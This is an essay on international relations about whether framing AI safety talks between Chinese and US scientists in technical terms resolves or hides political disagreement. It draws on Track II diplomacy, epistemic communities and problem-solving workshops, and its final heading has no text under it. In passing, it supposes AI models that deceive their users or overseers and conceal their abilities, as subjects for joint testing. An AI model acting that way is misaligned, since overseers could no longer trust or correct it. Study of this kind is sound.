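# Does technical framing settle or hide political disagreement in AI dialogues between scientists of rival states?

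## The question and the arguments on each side

Since the early Cold War, scientists from rival states have met unofficially to discuss technologies that frighten both sides. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest of these, and the meetings on it mostly bring together researchers from China and researchers from the United States and its allies. One series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in 2023. Diplomats call such meetings, in which participants speak only for themselves, Track II. In Track I, governments negotiate officially, and in Track 1.5, officials meet with outsiders. Organizers of Track II meetings on AI often keep the agenda technical, for instance by asking how to test a model for dangerous abilities, so that a political quarrel does not end the conversation. Observers disagree about whether this settles some of the political disagreement between the two sides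 or only hides it.

*Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), a commentary from Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, takes the hopeful view. It treats AI safety as political. Canada, the United States, Britain and the European Union share an approach based on rights and democratic values, but they define levels of risk differently and ask different things of developers. China defines the risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. The commentary argues that state-led efforts therefore "cannot escape politicization", but that exchanges between scientists can depoliticize the discussion because scientists work from evidence and are more comfortable than political leaders with admitting uncertainty and facing scrutiny. Xu and Sun, one writing from an American think tank and the other from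 Tsinghua University in Beijing, made the same case in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (2024). They complained that foreign-policy and military people filled most of the seats at Track II meetings on AI, and they wanted scientists to turn the talks toward technical problem-solving.

If states mean different things by "safety" because they value different things, it is not obvious what a scientist can do about it. Chatham House partly concedes this, noting that some scientists bring their own political bias and that policymakers can co-opt experts, reframe their findings or blame them.

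Technical framing means presenting a contested matter as a question of fact or method that experts can answer. It suits some matters less well than others. One of the hard ones is development rights, the claim that every state is entitled to build and use AI and so to have access to the chips, models and skills this needs. Engineers can measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, but they cannot determine by measurement whether the United States may refuse to sell China the chips.

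### Why technical talk might work

Part of the case rests on how scientists treat one another. The American sociologist Robert Merton, Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms to which scientists hold their colleagues:

- Universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the nationality, race or religion of the person who makes it.
- Communism, in the sense of common ownership: findings belong to everyone, and secrecy is a breach.
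- Disinterestedness: scientists answer to expert peers who can check their work, so honesty pays whatever their private motives.
- Organized skepticism: scientists withhold judgment until the evidence is in, and they treat no subject as too sacred to examine.

Unlike their diplomats, two researchers from hostile states who both accept these norms can agree in advance on what would count as an answer.

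Merton did not think scientists always follow the norms. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto that set off a long exchange in which German, French and English scientists accused enemy colleagues of dishonesty and incompetence. Merton took even this as a sign that scientists still held the norm of universalism, because an accusation of national bias is an insult only among people who value impartiality. His later footnote on a 1948 Soviet editorial, which claimed that all science is national, is more useful for AI. Merton granted that a nation's culture may steer its scientists toward some problems and away from others, but denied that it sets the criteria for a valid answer. Two delegations could therefore agree completely on how to measure whether a model deceives its users, and the decision to spend three days on deception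 instead of chip exports would still be political.

The other norms also depend on conditions. Disinterestedness works because peers can check published results, and Merton warned that scientists are more tempted to evade the norms when they deal mainly with lay people, who often cannot tell real expertise from borrowed authority. A Track II meeting is private, and what it produces goes to governments and newspapers. Merton also saw that common ownership of knowledge conflicts with treating technology as private property. AI companies and armies keep much of their most advanced work secret. The norms therefore probably constrain scientists less in private talks on AI than in a field such as astronomy.

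Even if scientists agree on small technical matters, it takes a further argument to show that this leads to anything larger. David Mitrany, the founder of functionalism, offered one. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, Mitrany (1948) complained that reformers would rather fight over a theory than work together on a problem. Functionalists advised states to cooperate first on technical tasks they all need done and to leave questions of sovereignty alone. They expected common work to build habits and loyalties across borders that would make harder cooperation possible later. Under this approach to AI, states would agree first on a shared method for testing models and only much later, if at all, on limits to what they may build.

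This assumes that the task serves everyone and that doing it does not shift power between them. A weather service comes close to meeting both conditions, but a joint test of whether a model can help design weapons does not, because it also reveals how capable the model is. A French reassessment of Mitrany, *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, argues that the weakness of functionalism is its excessive faith in common needs, which leads it to suggest that experts can resolve political conflicts by debating them.

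The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) reported in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, that early studies had not borne out Mitrany's hopes. They had found governments as protective of their autonomy in technical fields as in security. Governments also grew less willing to coordinate as they learned how it would hurt them politically. This second finding should worry anyone who hopes for spillover, because it suggests that technical cooperation may last only until governments understand its political consequences.

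Haas's own theory is more modest. It concerns the conditions under which experts change what governments want. An epistemic community, in this account, is a network of professionals with recognized expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share four things:

1. principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would change it;
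3. notions of validity, their own tests for deciding what counts as knowledge in the field;
4. a common policy enterprise, a set of problems to which they apply their skills in the conviction that people will be better off.

Such a network gains influence through uncertainty. When a problem's outcome depends on what other states do and its consequences can only be partly estimated, a government may not know where its own interest lies. A shock or crisis makes this clear, and the government turns to specialists. It uses their account of causes and effects to work out what it wants, which may differ from what it wanted before. Some of the specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view becomes routine. When members of one network advise several governments in this way, policies can converge without anyone having won a negotiation. In *The emergence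 of cooperation*, from the same journal issue, Adler (1992) traced a similar process in nuclear arms control, where an American community did much to create the international understanding on which cooperation rested. Adler found that this community was a coalition of factions with common rivals, so experts do not seem to need full agreement to have this influence.

Several of Haas's qualifications bear on AI. In his theory, the information that experts supply concerns physical or social processes and excludes guesses about other people's intentions. Much of what divides Washington and Beijing over AI is guesses of that kind. Haas also accepts that the distribution of power limits how far states follow expert preferences, and that policy choices remain political because they decide who gets what. Agreement on the facts does not always favour cooperation either. In talks on international commodity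 arrangements, the experts came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed.

Members of an epistemic community must also share values. Haas distinguishes these communities from ordinary professions, whose members may share causal beliefs and a body of knowledge without sharing principled commitments. A researcher in Beijing and one in Boston may agree on how a model could come to deceive the people who oversee it, but disagree on whether a state, a company or an international body should control the most powerful systems. By Haas's definition, they would then belong to a profession rather than an epistemic community, and the theory gives no reason to expect a profession to move two governments toward the same policy. The evidence for the theory is also thinner than its fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*,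 found that the idea had not developed much since 1992 and that most research studied groups of scientists in single cases. Single cases can show that experts sometimes matter, but they are a poor guide to how often.

### Why it might only hide the conflict

The opposing argument comes largely from people who watched experts at work in poor countries. Ferguson's *The anti-politics machine* (1990) examined development projects in Lesotho, a small country surrounded by South Africa. In a 1975 report, the World Bank described Lesotho as "virtually untouched by modern economic development". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, the report was meant to find problems that simple technical interventions could solve. The Thaba-Tseka project (1975 to 1984) was one such intervention. Ludewig's *Reading Notes* lists its sponsors as the World Bank, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization,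 the Canadian aid agency and Lesotho's government. Since 90 percent of the land was fit only for grazing, the sponsors concentrated on livestock and range management.

Projects of this kind regularly failed. Ferguson studied what they did anyway, which was to extend the reach of the state bureaucracy and turn poverty and powerlessness into "technical" problems for agencies to solve. Cochrane's *Quotes on the construction of "development"* reproduces a passage that goes further: the agencies' picture of the country denies "politics" and, so far as it succeeds, "suspends its effects". The organizers of a Track II meeting also want to suspend politics, for three days, but they disagree with Ferguson about whether doing so harms anyone.

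The anthropologist Tania Murray Li studied similar programmes in Indonesia and named the practice "rendering technical". In *Development, rendering technical, and practices of assemblage*, Li defines it as drawing the boundaries of a problem so that technical solutions fit inside. In programmes to reduce poverty, experts note that poor people lack education and assets or live in remote places, but leave out the social relations that made them poor. The poor end up looking responsible for their own condition. On this account, everything the experts include can be true.

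Technical framing could easily hide political disagreement in a meeting on AI. *Can the anti-politics machine be dismantled?*, a paper on why development stays depoliticized, argues that planners see politics as a source of uncertainty that can disrupt their projects. Organizers of a fragile dialogue have reason to see it the same way. If they define the problem as how to keep advanced AI under human control, the answers will concern tests and safeguards and leave out which humans should have that control.

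The analogy is imperfect because Ferguson and Li describe experts with authority over people who had little say in how the experts defined their problems. American and Chinese scientists meet more or less as equals, and either side can object to the agenda or leave. This sort of masking requires somebody who cannot object. In AI dialogues, that is most likely to be the states that are not in the room, many of which have no leading AI company and care a great deal about development rights. The critique is much weaker where the affected parties decide together what to discuss and say what they have left out. Haas offers a broader reply. All technical advice is socially conditioned to some degree, but to conclude that experts merely mask deeper forces "goes too far", because different experts are conditioned differently and later work can detect the distortions. That seems right, but it does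 not help a government that has to act before the later work arrives.

Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, gives a different reason for doubt, which would hold even if the scientists were perfectly honest and nobody were absent. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) begins with the 2000 US presidential election. The official result in Florida gave George W. Bush a margin of 537 votes out of almost six million, with more than 175,000 ballots uncounted because they seemed to show no vote or more than one. If the parties had handed the count to impartial experts, statisticians, engineers and psychologists would each have studied a different source of error, and someone would still have had to decide what makes a vote valid, even though the arithmetic was simple addition. An unofficial recount for the *Miami Herald* showed that either candidate could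 have won, depending on the criteria. The courts ended the matter in 36 days, and most Americans accepted the outcome without agreeing on the true count.

Sarewitz thinks environmental disputes resemble this one. Nature is so complicated that sound facts can support many positions, which Sarewitz calls an "excess of objectivity". Scientific disciplines add to the problem, even without corruption, because their members tend to value what they study. When two researchers reported in 2001 that genes from modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties, specialists in engineering plants attacked their laboratory methods, while specialists in ecosystems were more willing to see the finding as important.

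Uncertainty also tends to grow with the stakes. The US Department of Energy wanted to build a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. For more than a decade, research it sponsored put the flow of water through the rock there at between 0.1 and 1 millimetre a year. After outside reviewers pressed for direct sampling, seven independent experts gave a range of 1 to 30 millimetres. More research, by more people with more varied interests, had increased the uncertainty.

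Sarewitz and Haas disagree most sharply about whether governments know what they want before they turn to experts. In Haas's theory, governments are uncertain and undecided at first, and experts guide them. In the cases Sarewitz describes, the parties already know what they want, and experts supply them with supporting arguments. The two accounts are compatible if they apply at different times. Haas expects experts to have the most influence where decision makers hold no strong views and are regulating a subject for the first time. If he is right, a dialogue on a given AI topic has better prospects early, before each government has decided what it stands to lose.

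Haas and Sarewitz both discuss the protection of the ozone layer, and their different readings show how hard it is to settle the question from a successful case. Haas counts it as a case in which an epistemic community framed the issue, and notes that scientists employed in industry stood by their findings against their company's immediate interest. Sarewitz replies, in effect, that the problem was unusually simple because one group of chemicals was the main cause. Diplomats were already open to cuts before scientists had answered the major questions, and the manufacturer DuPont had invented substitutes, so scientific findings, diplomacy and business interests all supported the same outcome. Sarewitz accepts that research can reduce uncertainty when a problem is well bounded.

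Sarewitz proposes bringing the dispute over values into the open first, letting political institutions decide it, and then asking scientists to help reach the chosen goal. In a later exchange, Sarewitz and Pielke (2005) added in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg* that merely acknowledging how facts and values mix does little to produce practical alternatives. But the Florida dispute ended because the US Supreme Court ruled on it and most Americans accepted the process as legitimate. The United States and China have no such court above them. Rivals may have to choose between technical talk and no talk, which is a good reason to hold the meeting but not evidence that it settles anything.

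### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

Much of the argument runs together things that can happen separately. When scientists from rival states give a political dispute a technical form, it can end up in at least four conditions:

- Resolved: a government opposes a joint rule because it believes nobody could check compliance, scientists demonstrate a method that works, and the government drops its objection.
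- Set aside: the participants say openly that they disagree about chip exports and agree to spend the meeting on test methods.
- Masked: both sides sign a sentence saying that AI must stay "under human control", and one means control by the state while the other means control by companies that answer to courts.
- Turned into a proxy dispute: the two sides argue over how much computing power should trigger a safety review, and the real argument is about whose companies the number would catch.

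Agreeing to set a dispute aside is honest and can be sensible. Masking a dispute is more dangerous because someone may rely on an agreement that does not exist. Proxy disputes waste effort because no result can end them. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more generally that science often stands in for political and philosophical debates and does so badly.

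A consensus statement, the short text that participants sign and publish, can read the same under any of these outcomes, and knowing that a dialogue has survived does little to distinguish them. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) observes that joint research on AI governance intensified during 2025 while cooperation on policy broke down, and treats the research as groundwork for a time when political relations improve. The facts fit equally well with the possibility that the research survived because it touched nothing the governments were fighting over. The essay itself reports that such work rarely reaches policymakers.

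Better evidence comes from what people do when the facts change. Under a test Haas suggests, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if their causal beliefs proved wrong, whereas an interest group would carry on. So if a dispute has been resolved, someone should have given up a position to their own disadvantage, and officials should still accept the result once they take over the issue. In a proxy dispute, new data changes nobody's position, or each side's estimate drifts toward its own interest, and once the two sides agree on one number, someone objects to another.

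Showing that participants set a dispute aside requires a record from the time, such as an agenda, a chairman's note or a sentence in the statement itself. Recollections from years later are weaker evidence because people tend to remember having understood more than they did. Masking usually comes to light last, when two governments read the same sentence in incompatible ways or the Chinese and English texts turn out to differ. Participants may also name a disagreement in the meeting but leave it out of the published text, which sets it aside for them but masks it for their readers.

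Four questions bring out this evidence, and they apply to a Cold War conference as well as to a meeting on AI:

1. Who took part, and to whom did they answer? Merton's norms can do their work only if the participants answer mainly to their scientific peers. An adviser who reports to a ministry may hold the same norms and still have less room to follow them. Members of groups in conflict, for whom mediators designed the problem-solving workshop, stand in yet another position, since the dispute is their own.
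2. What did they treat as technical? The boundary of the problem matters as much as the answers inside it, and somebody chose it.
3. What did they leave out, and did anyone say so? Open acknowledgment marks the difference between setting a dispute aside and masking it, and the people best placed to notice an omission may have had no seat.
4. What happened when governments took up the result? A government that has to sign, pay or submit to inspection has a reason to look behind the wording, and a disagreement that the scientists resolved should survive that inspection better than one they only hid.

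## Problem-solving workshops, and what changes when the participants are scientists

A problem-solving workshop is a small, private meeting in which members of opposing groups analyse their conflict together, with outside help, instead of bargaining over it. Social scientists developed the method in the 1960s for people whose own governments or communities were fighting each other. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, draws on it to advise organizers of talks between AI researchers from China and the United States. Most of these researchers did not start the dispute between their governments and have no authority to end it. How much of the method they can use depends on how it works for the people it was designed for.

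### Burton's London meetings

John Burton, an Australian diplomat turned academic, ran the first workshop in London. The conflict researcher Mitchell reports in a history of Burton's practical work that sceptical colleagues had challenged him to show that new theories of perception and decision-making could help make progress on a conflict where diplomats had failed. Burton chose Konfrontasi, the low-level war Indonesia was waging against the new state of Malaysia, partly over Malaysia's possession of Sabah and Sarawak in northern Borneo. Participants from Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore met a panel of academics for a week in December 1965 and kept returning until May 1966. The archive entry for a confidential report on the first meeting, *Analysis of Conflict Conference (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore)* (1966), describes the participants as representatives of their governments.

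Burton called the technique controlled communication and, in *Controlled Communication in the Resolution of Conflict* (1969), likened it to social case work. As Mitchell explains the comparison, a good caseworker helps clients find their own answer without condemning them or imposing a cure. Burton also borrowed mathematicians' distinction between puzzles, which are well-structured questions that people can solve with existing tools, and problems, which people have to describe in a new way before they can solve them. He thought international conflicts were problems in this sense.

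The social scientist Fred Emery, who took part for the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for human relations research, wrote an account, *The Rationalization of Conflict*, within weeks of the last meeting. According to Emery (1966), the panel had three tasks. It kept a joint exploration going despite the hostility between the parties, helped them turn their views into a theory of the conflict that they all accepted as true, and guided them toward solutions on which their interests converged.

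The panel also insisted on two conditions. It kept the meetings secret and prepared a cover story in case of a leak, because politicians who have mobilized supporters behind a public position cannot easily move them to another. And it ruled out decisions. Emery knew from earlier conferences that people who expect to decide something will discuss only what seems likely to enter the decision, and will never explore mere possibilities. The group could choose what to discuss next, and each participant decided alone what to tell the government at home. (The confidential report contains a schedule of undertakings for each government, so the line may have been less clean than Emery drew it.)

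Emery openly describes the panel's mistakes. Some members raised Sabah and Sarawak immediately, and the participants responded by defending their governments' public positions. One member asked each party to list its pay-offs, as in a bargain, and they firmly refused. Others caused an angry scene by trying to make communal tensions part of the shared theory. The participants made progress only when the discussion moved to the British Strategic Reserve, a force that Britain kept in Singapore and Malaya. The panel had planned for such a move, with a rule to look for a subject on which the parties' interests converged and which lay as close as possible to the core of the dispute. Emery reports that once the participants had looked at the conflict from that starting point, they had little difficulty agreeing even about Borneo.

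Mitchell sees strong evidence that ideas and drafts from London contributed to the official settlement, which the governments were negotiating by May 1966. But much else had changed by then, including in Indonesia, where General Suharto had taken over most of President Sukarno's powers in March. The title of Thompson's *The Greatest Success of British Diplomacy in East Asia in Recent Years* comes from a Foreign Office official who claimed the credit for Britain in 1967. The workshop may have given useful ideas to governments that were already looking for a way to stop fighting, which would be a much smaller contribution than ending a war.

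### Kelman's workshops

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, sat on the panel for Burton's second workshop, on Cyprus, in the autumn of 1966, and later spent decades running workshops for Israelis and Palestinians. He described a typical one in the journal issue *Pioneers in Peace Psychology* (edited by Wessells, McKay and Roe, 2010). The organizers invite three to six people from each side, such as members of parliament, former ministers and officers, editors, and academics who explain the conflict to their own society in the press. They seldom invite current officials. They want people close to the political centre who will sit with the other side as equals. Two to four social scientists serve as the third party. They meet each side separately for four or five hours, then both sides together for about two and a half days, often over a weekend.

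Everyone hears the seven ground rules several times before the talking starts:

1. What people say stays private, and nobody may attribute a remark outside. There is no audience, no publicity and no record.
2. Participants address each other, and not their constituencies or the third party.
3. They analyse instead of scoring points.
4. They treat the conflict as a shared problem to solve.
5. Nobody expects them to reach agreement.
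6. Both sides are equal within the workshop, whatever their power outside it.
7. The third party only facilitates.

Kelman would not tape the sessions, even for research. In an ordinary debate, enemies speak for the record and listen for openings to attack. Without a record or an audience, they have less reason to do either. The university setting also helps. Kelman says the norms of conflict require people to be militant, unyielding and dismissive of the other side's fears. A university has different norms, and participants can follow them at less risk because talk there is "just academic".

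The substantive discussion begins with each side explaining what it needs and fears, under headings such as security, identity, dignity and recognition. Kelman holds that a lasting solution has to meet the basic needs of both parties, so neither can design one before it understands the other's needs. Participants also analyse how their interactions keep the conflict going. They then look together for options that would meet both sets of needs, and learn to influence each other by responding to fears instead of making threats.

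The third party does not propose solutions. It has three kinds of input, which Kelman and Cohen (1976), in *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, had already named:

- Content observations concern what people are saying. The facilitator summarizes, asks for clarification, or points out that two speakers agree more than they think.
- Process observations concern how the group is behaving, where this may reflect the conflict between the two societies.
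- Theoretical inputs offer a concept that may clarify the issue under discussion.

Guest and colleagues repeat an example of a process observation from Jones, a practitioner whose handbook they use. Two groups each believed its own side's politics was messy and the other's orderly, so each waited for the other to act first. Jones pointed out that they could not both be right, and the deadlock broke.

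Finally, the participants are supposed to carry new ideas home into their own side's political debate, so the organizers choose influential people. Kelman compares the meeting to a carpenter's workshop, which makes things for use elsewhere. But Kelman and Cohen recognized early that the conditions that best change minds may conflict with those that best carry the change into policy. A serving minister can act on a new idea but has little freedom to consider one, while an independent academic often has that freedom but little power to act.

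### What anyone can show about the effects

Nadim Rouhana, the most useful critic of these workshops, had run Israeli–Palestinian workshops with Kelman for eight years when he examined the evidence for the whole field in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (2000). The title is the psychologist Ronald Fisher's term for small-group discussions between unofficial representatives of groups or states in conflict, facilitated by an impartial team of social scientists. Rouhana treats the claim that workshops help as a series of steps. Participants have to learn something about the other side, remember it when they get home, and use it in what they say and do in politics. Then their words and actions have to alter the conflict.

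Rouhana found only anecdotal evidence for the steps that concern the participants themselves. Learning is the most plausible of these steps, because participants hear about the other side's needs and constraints from the other side rather than from their own experts. Researchers could test this step, at least in simulated conflicts, but they can hardly assign senior politicians at random to a workshop or a control group.

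A bigger worry is that participants may not retain what they learn. In the continuing workshops, Rouhana saw participants "unlearn". Between meetings they lived through new incidents that everyone around them explained from one point of view, and when they met again they could not always apply what they had understood before. Rouhana also cites a study by Bargal and Bar of Arab and Jewish high-school students. Between 1984 and 1988, the students' attitudes improved after workshops in some years and worsened in others. The researchers suspected that political events influenced the students more than the workshops did.

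Even participants who remember what they learned may keep quiet about it, because anyone who shows understanding for the enemy risks being accused of betrayal. Some people reword an insight so carefully for their own side that little of it remains.

Kelman claimed that the workshops had contributed to the 1993 Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) by preparing people who could negotiate, supplying ideas and improving the political atmosphere. Rouhana found no clear empirical evidence for this. The PLO was weak after the Gulf War and the Soviet Union had collapsed, so Israel had strategic reasons to negotiate anyway. Rouhana suggests, more modestly, that hundreds of unofficial meetings may have built support for negotiation among the elites on both sides, which the Israeli government could draw on once it wanted to talk. Rouhana lists other effects of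 this sort, for instance that an idea the stronger party rejects today may become useful if the balance of power shifts. All of these effects are plausible, but most can't be measured.

That leaves much to the judgment of the organizers, who have reasons to think well of their own work. Rouhana observes that organizers see the conflict mainly through the workshop and may mistake trust among a dozen people for trust between two societies.

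Later research has not closed the gap. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, inventoried 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian projects from 1992 to 2004 and interviewed many of the organizers. The organizers shared beliefs about how ideas from such meetings reach politics, but nobody had validated those beliefs, and few organizers planned strategically for the transfer. Çuhadar and Dayton also cite a more favourable result, Fisher's comparison of nine violent and protracted conflicts, which found that workshops often helped peacebuilding overall. That result calls for some caution, because workshops happen only where the parties are willing to meet, and a comparison of workshops that took place leaves out those that never happened. Mitchell recalls that a planned workshop on Kashmir fell through when the 1971 war began, and that after the 1967 war Palestinians refused to talk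 to Israelis at all.

### Scientists in place of protagonists

Kelman's participants were conflict protagonists, meaning members of a group that was party to the conflict. AI researchers from rival states are citizens of the parties, but their citizenship may account for little of what they contribute to a dialogue. Some do have grievances. A Chinese engineer may be unable to buy the best chips, and an American one may suspect Chinese competitors of copying an employer's models. Many others have few complaints about each other. If a facilitator asked them what China fears from American AI policy, or what the United States fears from China's, they would answer much as any well-informed newspaper reader would. Kelman invited academics too, but chose people who specialized in the conflict. Participants who don't would have little to offer in the exchange of needs and fears, and the joint analysis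 that builds on it would be amateur political science.

Scientists already follow the academic norms that Kelman had to borrow from the university to displace the norms of conflict. One of these, Merton's universalism, is to judge a claim without regard to who makes it, which is close to what the workshop's ground rules require. Jones offers some support for relying on a shared profession. He suggests that if a group of Indians and Pakistanis is stuck, a smaller group of submariners from both countries might get further, because they trust each other's experience. But the submariners would be using their shared background to analyze the conflict, by working on a question that the larger group had found too hard. AI researchers who discuss only AI don't find out whether their good relations would survive a discussion of export controls.

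A shared profession also provides the larger community that Emery thought every workshop needed, one to which the parties and the facilitators all owe something. The London panel used Maphilindo, a regional grouping that the parties had themselves proposed. Emery thought it "dangerously misleading" to appeal to mankind at large. Organizers of AI dialogues come close to this when they cite catastrophes that would affect everyone, but they may have little choice, since the United States and China belong to no smaller community with a strong influence on both. The profession is a more concrete alternative, but governments are not members of it, whereas the states that had to settle Konfrontasi were part of the region.

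Most of the ground rules transfer easily. Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The hardest rule to keep is that nobody expects agreement. Guest and colleagues suggest, with good reason, that organizers consider publishing a summary after the meeting. If each country holds back on safety because it assumes the other will not reciprocate, a public sign that experts in both are worried could help. But writing for publication means participants have to think about an audience again. People who have to sign a joint statement will spend the day before the deadline on what they can all sign, which is the narrowing that Emery wanted to prevent. The easiest way to finish is to choose words that each side can interpret in its own way.

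The third party's inputs also change when the participants are scientists. Jones used "theoretical inputs" to mean findings from research on conflict. Guest and colleagues adapt the idea so that a facilitator would supply findings on AI safety, or proposals such as licences for training the most advanced models. This gives the facilitator more influence over the substance than Kelman allowed, although they also ask organizers to let participants shape the results. Content observations may matter more, because some terms carry different nuances in English and Chinese. The usual Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", so two researchers could agree that it is important while thinking of different dangers. Process observations lose most of their purpose, since a facilitator can hardly show how the group mirrors the conflict if the group never discusses it. Their best remaining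 use may be to point out which subjects everyone avoids.

Scientists also have different audiences when they return home. Kelman chose people with a public or a party behind them, and few scientists have either. They have employers, students and sometimes a ministry that asks their advice, and Guest and colleagues expect much of the influence to come from private conversations with participants' own institutions. This is closer to Haas's account of experts advising uncertain governments than to Kelman's account of politicians changing a debate. One clear advantage is that technical knowledge can outlast hostile events. Rouhana's participants lost their insights after such events because those insights concerned how the other side saw them. A method for testing whether a model conceals its abilities still works after new sanctions, and a scientist can explain it without sounding sympathetic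 to an enemy. But knowing the method will not help a researcher or a minister understand why the other government responded to the sanctions as it did.

Participants' ties to government complicate all of this, because they differ between the two countries. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to be closer to their government on average than Americans are to theirs. They mention the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops advanced models with money from the central and city governments and has arguably no American equivalent. Closer ties may limit what Chinese participants can say and affect how others interpret their words. A workshop can cope with unequal ties if everyone knows about them. In the workshops that Rouhana describes, the Palestinians took part only with the explicit approval of the PLO and with one of its members present, while the Israelis were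 mainstream figures whose law forbade them to meet PLO representatives. Closer ties can also help, because a participant who reports to officials has a way of reaching them. But they make silence harder to interpret. If a Chinese researcher does not object to a sentence about the control of AI, the Americans cannot easily tell whether the researcher agrees or is being cautious.

### How the 2023 guide made the transfer

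Guest and colleagues wrote about unofficial meetings, mostly of people with technical training, on catastrophic risks from AI systems that do not do what their developers intend. They found little research on such meetings, so they combined three strands of evidence and stated the limits of each.

For the first strand, past events, Guest and colleagues looked for meetings that had brought together people from countries on bad terms to reduce the risk from a powerful technology, and chose three cases. The Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, are the closest match, but they are decades old and few Chinese scientists took part. At the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, biologists drew up influential safety guidelines, but by Guest and colleagues' count only 12 of the 139 participants came from institutions in countries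 not allied to the United States, and 6 of those were Swiss. The third case, a series of workshops on AI ethics between Eastern and Western countries that began in 2019, does not focus on catastrophic risks.

The second strand is the literature on Track II diplomacy, mostly two practical handbooks, one by Burgess and Burgess and the other by Jones. Guest and colleagues warn that both deal mainly with violent conflict, particularly between groups within a state, and that AI dialogues are different. The third strand is Guest and colleagues' own experience of AI governance, though they say they have little experience of such dialogues. Rouhana found only anecdotal evidence that the workshops achieve their aims with the people they were designed for. The second strand is therefore advice from experienced people about a different situation, and should not be treated as a tested method.

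They derive from these strands what they call collaborative truth-seeking, a spirit in which participants try to find things out together instead of negotiating. They compare it to the problem-solving workshop and quote Jones on joint analysis. But Jones is describing joint analysis of the underlying causes of the dispute, whereas participants in the AI dialogue analyze AI and not the dispute.

Guest and colleagues suggest that facilitators ask participants to set aside broader disagreements, including those about relations between the United States and China, and they recommend putting technical discussions on the agenda. Their main reason is that technical problems more often have clear "right answers" that people can work toward together, whereas political disagreements tend to be intractable. They add that joint technical work can build habits that make later policy talks easier, which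 is a smaller version of what Mitrany hoped for. They also call setting politics aside a difficult trade-off and note that policy dialogues matter too.

This advice is respectable by the standard of openness. A facilitator who asks people to put a quarrel aside has named it, so the people present know the disagreement has been set aside. Readers of the published summary may not know this, because Guest and colleagues suggest listing topics that need more research or on which participants have no consensus, but do not suggest listing the political questions the meeting left out.

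The argument from right answers is weaker than it looks. In Burton's terms, it supports discussing puzzles rather than problems, and much of AI safety is not yet a puzzle. Even researchers in the same laboratory can disagree about what would count as evidence that a model is safe. The guide's second recommendation is also in tension with the first. To avoid spreading knowledge of how to build more powerful systems, Guest and colleagues want discussions to focus on conceptual issues and avoid technical specifics, but right answers are most common in the specifics. A meeting that followed both recommendations would discuss technical matters at the level of generality where it is hardest to prove anyone wrong.

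They also give stronger reasons for a narrow agenda, which do not depend on questions having right answers. Officials may see a private discussion of relations between two countries as an unauthorized attempt to make foreign policy. Colleagues may accuse participants of dealing with an adversary. Discussing military uses of AI may leave participants more interested in winning a race than in avoiding an accident. A narrow agenda offers some protection against all three.

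### Whether to bring the conflict into the room

Kelman designed a meeting where participants discuss the conflict itself, while Guest and colleagues advise organizers to keep it out of the discussion. Both are trying to get participants to do more than exchange official positions, and there is a good case for each approach.

The best argument for Kelman's approach is that some parts of a conflict cannot be discussed anywhere else. Harold Saunders, who had practised both official and unofficial diplomacy, wrote in the National Research Council's *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (2000) that people "do not negotiate about their identities, historic grievances, dignity, hopes, or fears." If diplomats cannot discuss such things and scientists choose not to, the two governments will keep guessing about each other and will interpret any technical agreement based on those guesses. Suppose that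 American and Chinese researchers agree on a registry of large computer clusters. Chinese officials who believe that the United States wants to keep China behind will see it as a list of targets for the next export ban. The researchers might have been prepared for this reaction if they had spent an afternoon discussing what each country fears, but nothing in the technical work would have prepared them for it.

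The first argument for the narrower agenda is that AI researchers have no mandate to discuss the balance of power and no special knowledge of it, and they may endanger their careers by trying. They can, however, contribute something on testing and safeguards that diplomats cannot. Rouhana could not demonstrate the benefits of airing a conflict, so organizers who avoid doing so are not giving up a proven remedy. The London meetings also support the narrower agenda, because the participants fell back on their governments' positions as soon as the panel raised Sabah and Sarawak directly.

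Putting the conflict on the agenda does not guarantee that anyone confronts it, either. Rouhana complains that many organizers seem to assume the trouble lies in how people think or get along, regardless of what is happening to land, resources and power outside the workshop. Li found something similar among development experts in Indonesia, who defined poverty as a problem their own techniques could address. A facilitator who treats a struggle over power as a misunderstanding depoliticizes it as thoroughly as an engineer could.

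For scientists with few grievances and no mandate, the narrower agenda seems the better starting point, mostly because it suits what they know and protects them, but it is a poor place to stop. The London panel also avoided confronting the main dispute directly, but it chose a substitute topic because it was close to that dispute, and the participants then returned to the subject of Borneo. Organizers who follow Guest and colleagues would more naturally choose a topic because it is far from the dispute, and the guide leaves the return to later policy dialogues that others may or may not hold. Emery's rule would favour technical questions that bear on what the governments dispute, such as whether an inspector could verify a limit on training without learning how a model works. Researchers can make progress on that question without settling who should accept the limit, and their answer would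 matter to the people who have to settle it.

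## The Pugwash Conferences

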